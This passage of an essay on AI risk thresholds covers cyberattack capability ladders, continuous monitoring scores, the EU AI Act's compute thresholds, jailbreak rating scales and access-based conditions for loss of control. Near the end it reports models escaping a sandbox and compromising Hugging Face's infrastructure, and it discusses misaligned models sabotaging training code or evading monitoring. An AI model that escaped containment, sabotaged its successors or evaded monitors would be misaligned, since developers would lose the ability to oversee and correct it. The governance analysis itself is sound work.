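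The capability evidence is firmer. It comes from a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), except GPT-4o, which was limited to 10 million.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
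| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models look the same by number of steps but quite different by number of completed attacks, although ten attempts each are too few to be confident of the difference.

The proposed scale runs from assisted multi-step attacks, through finding vulnerabilities autonomously, to breaking into hardened targets from start to finish without human help. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the simulated attack at least some of the time. Anterola and colleagues deliberately made this level pass-or-fail. No model had passed before 2026, and a company would find it harder to dispute the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding than a cut-off of, say, 5 percent. They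 fix the token budget because models succeed more often with more tokens, and the improvement shows no sign yet of levelling off.

For the discovery rung, they suggest a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities, on which the best success rate was about 20 percent. They judge that teams of AI agents have already passed this rung for open-source software, where one project reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities. They do not think this shows that AI can break into hardened targets.

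The lowest level is less robust than the researchers intend. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one noisy run can't decide the result. But with the method they chose, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25 percent. The test is also likely to miss models that succeed only occasionally. A model that would succeed in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten, though more attempts would reduce that chance.

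It is also unclear how the rungs fit together. The paper treats completing the simulated attack as the lowest rung, but later calls it "the end-to-end rung", and it names no separate test for hardened targets. More importantly for the severity formula, the proposal doesn't assign a severity to each rung. The researchers estimated harm only for a model like Mythos Preview, and they say the lowest rung would stay the same even if their dollar figures changed. An analyst could use their method to estimate the missing severities, but she would need new success rates and attack volumes for every rung.

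### Continuous scores

With a continuous score, nobody has to sort models into levels at all. The three-factor score that Huang and colleagues tested on 13 models is one example, though it gives each model a fixed value at the time of testing. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a score that a monitoring system would keep updating while people use an AI system. They define risk as expected harm,

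R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) the harm it would do and p(ω) its probability. This has the same form as the severity formula, with outcomes in place of capability levels.

The monitor cannot see inside the AI system. It predicts what the system will do next, measures how surprising the actual behavior is, and infers whether the risk probably comes from the system's data, its hardware or the model itself. It then chooses an intervention and updates its predictions.

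Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies confidently, without citing a source, that no special review is necessary. The monitor had assigned this kind of answer a 4 percent probability, so the answer's surprise is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, which is above the alarm level of 2.5. The monitor rates the risk from the data at 0.977, from the hardware at 0.011 and from the model at 0.036. Because the data rating is above 0.9, the monitor disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives another confident answer. It predicts the data rating will then fall to about 0.02.

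Nobody has tested whether this works. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they have not validated the method on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. They prove many mathematical results about it, but these depend on conditions such as well-calibrated estimates and effective interventions. They assumed all the numbers in the example, including the inputs to the ratings, so it shows how the calculation would go but isn't evidence that a monitor could correctly trace a bad answer to bad data.

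Even if the monitor worked, its ratings could saturate. In the example, a rating is the probability that a hidden measure of risk is above zero, so it cannot exceed 1. The hidden measure for the data averages 0.5, which gives the rating of 0.977. If that average doubled to 1 with the same uncertainty, the rating would rise only to 0.99997. A continuous score therefore needs fine gradations and enough range to distinguish high risks from even higher ones.

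The monitor's ratings also depend mainly on what a system does. A dangerous skill that a model never used would affect them only if somebody had built it into the monitor's starting assumptions. Acting on a score also still requires thresholds. In the example, the monitor starts to intervene on the data at 0.3 and intervenes more strongly at 0.9.

### What happens at the top level

Grading delays saturation but does not prevent it. Once all four models in the earlier example reach level 3, the total stays at 400 no matter how much further they improve.

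This has already happened to some extent with OpenAI's levels. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the update when GPT-6 Astra reached that level in cybersecurity in September 2026. Astra may also have reached the highest stage of the proposal's ladder for cyberattacks, which is autonomous intrusion into hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers much the same ability, and the company gave Astra that rating only six weeks after the proposal's date. However, the outside evidence for the rating was less conclusive than OpenAI's own.

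An obvious reply is to add levels. If the analyst defines a level 4 with a severity of 1,000 and one of the four models reaches it, the total rises from 400 to 1,300. Earlier totals remain comparable if she keeps the old severities and no earlier model belonged at the new level. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and it calls its critical levels "level 1", which leaves room for more levels.

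A yearly schedule could easily be too slow, though. Claude Opus 4.6, from February's generation of models, completed none of its ten simulated attacks, while Mythos Preview, from April's, completed six of ten. It would be safer to define a new level whenever a model first reaches the second-highest level. Developers may object that they cannot describe abilities so far ahead, and Anthropic did stop specifying safeguards two levels ahead because it found this too rigid. But an analyst needs only a provisional description of the next level to measure progress towards it, and the developer can decide on safeguards later, when it knows more.

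An open-ended scale avoids the need to keep adding levels. Such a scale could measure the pace of AI progress compared with its past trend. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for automated AI research of progress five times faster than trend for at least three months. An analyst could instead record the multiple, which has no maximum.

Most tests have a maximum score, since no model can succeed more than 100 percent of the time. Evaluators could get around this by measuring how many tokens a model needs to complete the simulated attack half the time, instead of how often it succeeds with 100 million tokens. That number can keep falling long after models are certain to succeed with the full budget. Evaluators would also need harder targets, because this measure would still not cover abilities that the simulated attack doesn't require.

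Having a top level is harmless only if a misaligned model at that level would almost certainly cause the worst possible outcome, because greater capability could not then make it more dangerous. Neither OpenAI's Critical level nor Google DeepMind's critical levels are defined in anything like these terms.

### Who chooses the severities?

The severities of 1, 10 and 100 are invented, and real ones would also depend heavily on judgment. Redwood Research's guesses about takeover risk already include a rising chance that the model is misaligned, so using them as severities and multiplying by P(M and L = k) would count misalignment twice.

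The choice of severities can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose company A has one misaligned model at level 3 and company B has five at level 2. If levels 1, 2 and 3 have severities of 1, 10 and 100, A's total is 100 and B's is 50. If the analyst instead gives level 2 a severity of 30, B's total rises to 150 and B looks more dangerous.

Some comparisons don't depend on the exact numbers, however. Let Nₖ be the number of misaligned models at level k or higher, and let s₀ be zero. The total can then be written as

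total = Σₖ Nₖ × (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)

At the earlier date in the four-model example, four misaligned models are at level 1 or higher, two are at level 2 or higher and one is at level 3. The total is 4 × 1 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 90 = 112, as before. At the later date, all three counts are four. None of the counts has fallen and two have risen, so the total is higher for any severities that increase from one level to the next. People can therefore agree that the situation has deteriorated even if they disagree about how much worse level 3 is.

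There is no such agreement for companies A and B, because B has more misaligned models at level 2 or higher and A has more at level 3. An analyst should publish the counts along with the total, so that readers can substitute their own severities and see whether a conclusion depends on them.

### Capabilities that do not rise together

A single ladder of capability levels makes sense only if models become more dangerous along one dimension, which is doubtful even within cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but the model's lead in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget was less clear. They therefore track the two skills separately. Developers likewise give biology, cybersecurity and AI research separate ratings.

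Separate ratings can still miss dangerous combinations. OpenAI warns that a model that has strong cyber skills and can act on its own for long periods might get past sandboxing and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. Adding up a severity for each skill would understate this danger. Giving every combination its own severity would avoid the problem, but with three levels in each of four areas, there would be 81 combinations to rate.

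Modelling whole routes to harm is more manageable because it shows which combinations matter. If every step in a route must succeed, progress on one step has a limited effect. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of making a good plan from 50 percent to 100 percent. The chance that the whole attack succeeds doubles if nothing else changes, and further improvement in planning adds nothing. Improving several steps at once can do much more. For an attack with four steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 90 percent increases overall success from about 6 percent to 66 percent.

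This works reasonably well for cyberattacks, because evaluators can simulate a whole attack and count successes, but much less well for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues found that models had saturated tests of planning, while there was little evidence about making and spreading a weapon. No test was at once unsaturated, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole process, so they did not set a biological floor. There are also almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check an estimate against. An AI takeover has no precedent, so severities for misaligned models would rest on even less evidence.

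### More boundaries to dispute

Each additional capability level gives a developer another boundary to defend and another chance to reword or reinterpret a threshold in its own favour. Google DeepMind's boundary between significant and severe harm leaves a lot of room for this. The company may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be reasonable when the first alert came too early, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evidence.

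More levels also make it easier to express doubt. If an analyst thinks a misaligned model is 60 percent likely to be at level 2 and 40 percent likely to be at level 3, its expected severity is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46

If new evidence made the two levels equally likely, this figure would rise to 55. She can make that change without declaring that the model has crossed a threshold, and a colleague who disagrees can say by how much. With a single threshold, the same disagreement would often lead them to opposite conclusions.

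Safeguards usually depend on which level a model is judged to have reached. Google DeepMind has to write a safety case at a critical level but not at a tracked one, so a company in its position has an incentive to place a borderline model at the tracked level. An intermediate level could make the lower placement easier, because the company would still be acknowledging some danger and taking some precautions. But because the intermediate level carries lighter duties, the company also has less reason to deny that a model has reached it. Developers could weaken the incentive to choose the lower level by publishing the probability they give to each level, and by applying the stricter safeguards whenever the probability of the higher level passes a figure they set in advance.

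## Thresholds that depend on other models, a baseline or access

Developers have to keep adding capability levels as models reach the top one. A relative threshold depends on something outside the model that changes over time, such as the best current model or the tools attackers already have, so it shifts without anyone rewriting it. Other thresholds depend on access, meaning what a model's deployers allow it to reach.

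Any of these thresholds can distinguish between models that have all passed a fixed threshold. But if a threshold rises as other models or tools improve, every model can become more dangerous while its classification stays the same.

### Scores that double without changing the result

Suppose a regulator flags every model that scores within 10 percent of the best one on an open-ended capability scale. Three models score 50, 55 and 60, and a year later their successors score 100, 110 and 120.

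| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50, 55, 60 | 100, 110, 120 |
| Relative line (90 percent of the best score) | 54 | 108 |
| Models above the relative line | 55 and 60 | 110 and 120 |
| Models above a fixed line at 54 | 55 and 60 | All three |

The regulator flags the last two models both times, although every score has doubled. A model with score x is above the line when

x ≥ 0.9 × (best score)

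Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't affect this condition, so growth that all models share can't saturate it. The fixed line does saturate, because all three later models are above it. But the relative line exempts a model that scores 100, two-thirds more than the best model scored a year earlier. If the weakest model is the only misaligned one on both dates, the count of models that are both misaligned and flagged stays at zero, even though the misaligned model has become twice as capable.

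A relative line can still saturate if the weaker companies catch up. With scores of 112, 115 and 120, all three models are within 10 percent of the best. The line can also rise too far. If one company has an unreleased model that scores 150 and the regulator counts it, the line moves to 135, and all three public models escape scrutiny because they now fall below it.

The regulator could avoid most of the confusion by publishing the position of the line along with the list of flagged models. Readers could then see that the line had doubled from 54 to 108, which the list alone would not show.

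### How European law defines the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk". The main test, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its kind.

The Act combines this moving definition with a fixed number. Under Article 51, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can change the number, and the recital mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

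Those two reasons may require opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep it at the same level of capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years 10^25 operations will achieve what 2.7 × 10^26 did at the start. Cheaper computing, however, lets more companies exceed the threshold, so the Commission would have to raise it to cover only the most advanced models.

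Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews to adjust the number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a more automatic method, called "frontier-connected" thresholds. Every three months, a regulator would identify the largest model so far, measured by training compute. Extra reporting rules would then apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute.

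If the largest model had taken 5 × 10^26 operations, the line would be at 5 × 10^25. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 would be above the Act's fixed threshold but below the relative line. The regulator's choice of distance could move the line tenfold. The paper also considers distances of half an order of magnitude and one and a half, which would put the line at about 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^25.

Computing power is only a proxy for capability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest testing capability more directly. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They took the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models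 differ most. This gave

score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

where K, S, M and P are the fractions of correct answers on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The regulator would choose a borderline model as the reference. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration, and it scored 0.99. A model that got 70, 50, 60 and 90 percent on the four tests would score about 1.37 and count as having high-impact capabilities.

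The highest possible score on this scale is 4.90, which requires perfect marks on all four tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. They also recommend reviewing the threshold every six months and raising it as the best models improve. Some models would then lose their high-impact status without having changed. If benchmarks had also been replaced, nobody could directly compare new scores with old ones to see how far capabilities had risen.

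Such a system makes sense if the aim is to concentrate a regulator's limited staff on the leading companies, but it is a poor guide to which models are safe to leave alone. The Act offers some protection against this, because the presumption based on computing power can still apply to a model that has fallen behind. The Commission can also designate a model individually, taking into account its autonomy, number of users and access to tools.

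### How the Code of Practice compares models

Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter involves several comparisons between models, but few are meant to identify the most capable one. A company that signs the code gathers information about each risk from outside its own model, for example by studying the capabilities of other models on the market. It also considers serious incidents involving similar models, then decides whether the risk is acceptable using tiers it has defined itself.

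The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. This forecast is relative to the company's own models, so companies at different tiers will forecast different events.

Other comparisons can reduce a company's duties. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The evidence includes benchmark results and features such as the model's architecture. Companies seldom have this information about a rival's model, so they will mostly compare a model with their own earlier ones. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that similarly safe or safer models can be exempt from publishing summaries.

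Comparisons like these need a fixed reference model. If each release only had to resemble the one before it, a company could release ten models, each 5 percent more capable than the last, and the tenth would be 63 percent more capable than the original.

### When safeguards depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their promises conditional on what other companies do. These clauses affect what a company must do about a model that has crossed the capability threshold, but they don't change the threshold itself.

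OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

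The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor prevents OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but that company's conduct still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall. The limit on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because one company's contribution can seem small next to a large existing risk. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and ten other companies would each add 0.1 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each could call its addition minor, but together they would raise the risk to about 3 percent.

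Anthropic's clauses, in the version of its policy that took effect in April 2026, mostly strengthen its safeguards. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
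| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses don't cover. Its promise to delay when it has the lead may also be hard to trigger. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about level on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

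The same policy has a sensible rule about comparisons with competitors. If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, but defends going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, its Risk Report must discuss its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to alert the public. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists.

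### Danger beyond what existing tools allow

Evaluators can also measure a model against a baseline, which is what people could do without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the baselines its members used for biological weapons. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic at the time used the online resources available in 2023. Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available when the assessment took place.

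The Frontier Model Forum saw drawbacks in both approaches. A current baseline creates a "shifting goalpost". As general resources improve, a new model may seem to add little even if its absolute capabilities are dangerous. A baseline fixed to one year prevents this but may be too inflexible in the long run. Some invented scores show the difference.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 100 |
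| Tools already available | 40 | 90 |
| Gain over current tools | 20 | 10 |
| Gain over 2021 tools, which score 10 | 50 | 90 |

The 2026 model is much more capable than the 2024 model, but its gain over current tools is half as large as the 2024 model's was. The improvement shows up when both are measured against the 2021 baseline. But if the threshold were a 30-point gain over that baseline, both models and nearly all their successors would exceed it. The fixed baseline would bring back the saturation that a relative threshold was supposed to fix.

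OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document, uses both types of baseline. In the lowest tier for weapons, a model gives minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines. In the next tier, a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As public information improves, one model could fit both descriptions because it adds little to what anyone can find in 2026 but a great deal to what they could use in 2021.

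A current baseline is especially awkward when it includes other AI models. Imagine that criminals carry out five successful attacks a year without AI, and 20 if they can use either of two equally good models. If the baseline for each model includes the other, each company can truthfully report that its model adds no attacks, even though the two models are together responsible for 15 a year. A regulator would have to assess them jointly to find this out.

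### Jailbreak ratings with a moving zero

The clearest recent example of a moving baseline is a pair of scales for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic published a draft in July 2026 that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, regardless of the other factors.

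Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that lets a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool can, gets a severe rating. A jailbreak that lets a present-day model do essentially the same thing gets a rating of zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, released a similar scale. Kumari reports in *Explained* that this is an initial version, open to public comment until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores each of four factors from zero to three, and the factors are much like those in Anthropic's draft. The gain in capability counts most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

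A zero for capability gain means that the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, so a zero in 2028 could describe a much more powerful attack than a zero in 2026. The top of the scale seems to move as well. Tom's Hardware says a three means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards. That level will rise as models improve. The Forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and it advises against relying on the draft yet.

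A moving zero is reasonable because these scales are meant to help security teams decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A team with 50 known jailbreaks can usually leave the ones that give attackers nothing new for later. Anthropic uses similar reasoning for the filters on Claude Fable 5, which are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can already find a vulnerability, Anthropic thinks it is better to let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it.

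The ratings would track the total danger from cyberattacks poorly, though. If every other model on the market could already shut down a hospital's network, a jailbreak that let one more model do it would score zero for capability gain.

### What a system can reach

Two copies of the same model can have very different access, so an access condition can separate deployments that would score the same on any capability test. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes sabotage opportunities partly depends on access. It requires only moderate abilities, and whether a system with those abilities meets it depends on how heavily people rely on the system and which sensitive assets it can reach.

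Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence developers use to judge its safety. Systems in government and other high-stakes settings may meet the threshold later. Anthropic recommends that developers give a strong argument that such systems will not carry out sabotage. At first, this argument can rely heavily on the system's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably also need to restrict what the system can access, review its code and monitor its behavior.

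In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues put access at the centre of their proposals. They do so because researchers still understand too little about which capabilities and propensities would lead to a loss of control, while people can already manage the conditions in which they use AI. They divide these conditions into three parts:

- **Deployment context.** This is what people use the system for and where. They should ask whether the setting is high-stakes, as in the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
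- **Affordances.** These are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world. People should ask whether the task really needs each one, and what harmful actions it would make possible.
- **Permissions.** These are the system's authorisations to use its affordances. People should grant only the minimum that the task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.

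An AI assistant in a hospital's IT department might have a connection to the email server, which is an affordance, but permission only to draft messages. Its developer could improve its writing or programming without changing that connection or permission, and the hospital could let it send messages without changing the model.

Other policies also take access into account. Companies that follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life, and can define those points by user access or affordances. OpenAI lists restricted permissions among its possible safeguards against a misaligned model. Kumari writes that jailbreaks can do more damage when the model is connected to a company's databases and software than when it is a basic chatbot.

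### How an access condition could saturate

To add access to the two-condition definition, let A mean that a deployment gives a model wide access to sensitive systems. A dangerous deployment now requires misalignment, capability and access. Once every model meets the capability condition, the share of deployments in the dangerous class is

P(M and A) = P(A) × P(M | A)

In the earlier example, all 20 models are above the capability line and four are misaligned. If each model has one deployment, six deployments have wide access, and one of those six is misaligned, then 5 percent of deployments meet the new definition, compared with 20 percent under the old one. Knowing whether a deployment has wide access provides 0.88 bits of information, more than the capability condition provided when only five models met it.

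If companies then give all 20 models wide access, P(A) becomes 100 percent and the share rises to 20 percent, even if no model has improved. Every model now meets the access condition, so the definition again reduces to misalignment alone.

Movement in that direction seems likely. Stix and colleagues describe growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI in more complex and important settings, with broader affordances and permissions. They add that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Reliance can also grow quickly. In 2026, Claude came to lead a much larger share of Anthropic's research within months.

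Companies will presumably give the widest access to the models they trust most. This could make misalignment rarer among those models, but only if the companies' alignment tests are good enough to justify the trust. An analyst who assumed that access and misalignment were independent would miss this effect.

A rise in access is much easier to reverse than a rise in capability, because a company can withdraw a permission without retraining the model. But withdrawing access becomes more disruptive as the company relies more on the model. If staff have stopped doing a task themselves, the company may be reluctant to take that task away from the model, even after a worrying test result.

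### Two copies of one model

A company might run two identical copies of a frontier model. One solves practice problems in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The other works on the company's research, writing training code, launching experiments and helping to evaluate the next model. The copies have the same skills, and if one has a hidden misaligned aim, so does the other.

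| Threshold refers to | Separates the copies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | No | Both copies get the same score |
| Existing tools | No | Both copies have the same abilities to compare with those tools |
| Access | Yes | Only the research copy can reach sensitive systems |

A threshold based on other models could also exempt both copies as soon as a competitor released a much more capable model, even though the research copy could still do as much damage inside the company as before.

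A baseline would be misleading for a similar reason. The research copy can add danger even if the public can already use an equally capable model, because members of the public cannot use that model to edit this company's training code. Baselines work best for misuse, because criminals can often substitute one tool for another. They are badly suited to sabotage by the model itself, where much of the danger comes from access that only one system has.

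OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control also put both copies in the same tier, because the tiers are based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive and evade monitoring, which are the same for both. OpenAI considers its deployment plans separately, when it chooses safeguards.

The access condition is therefore the best of the three for this case, provided the sandbox works. According to CSIS's account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, exploited vulnerabilities and compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure. An evaluator has to consider both the access a model is given and the access it could gain on its own, and judging the second requires measuring the model's capabilities.

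This makes capability measurements useful again, even when every frontier model has passed the general threshold. The evaluator needs to know whether this model can escape from this sandbox, and the answer may be different for another model or a better sandbox. Isolation might be almost enough to show that a weak model can't escape, but it is much less reassuring for a model at OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, which can attack hardened systems.

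A verdict based on access can also become outdated as soon as that access changes. An engineer could assign the sandboxed copy to research by changing a few settings, and the old assessment would no longer apply. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if a significant change in deployment conditions means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. But a company might widen access through 50 small permissions, none of them significant by itself. To prevent this, it could keep a list of everything each deployment can reach and decide in advance how much access anyone may add before the model needs a new assessment.
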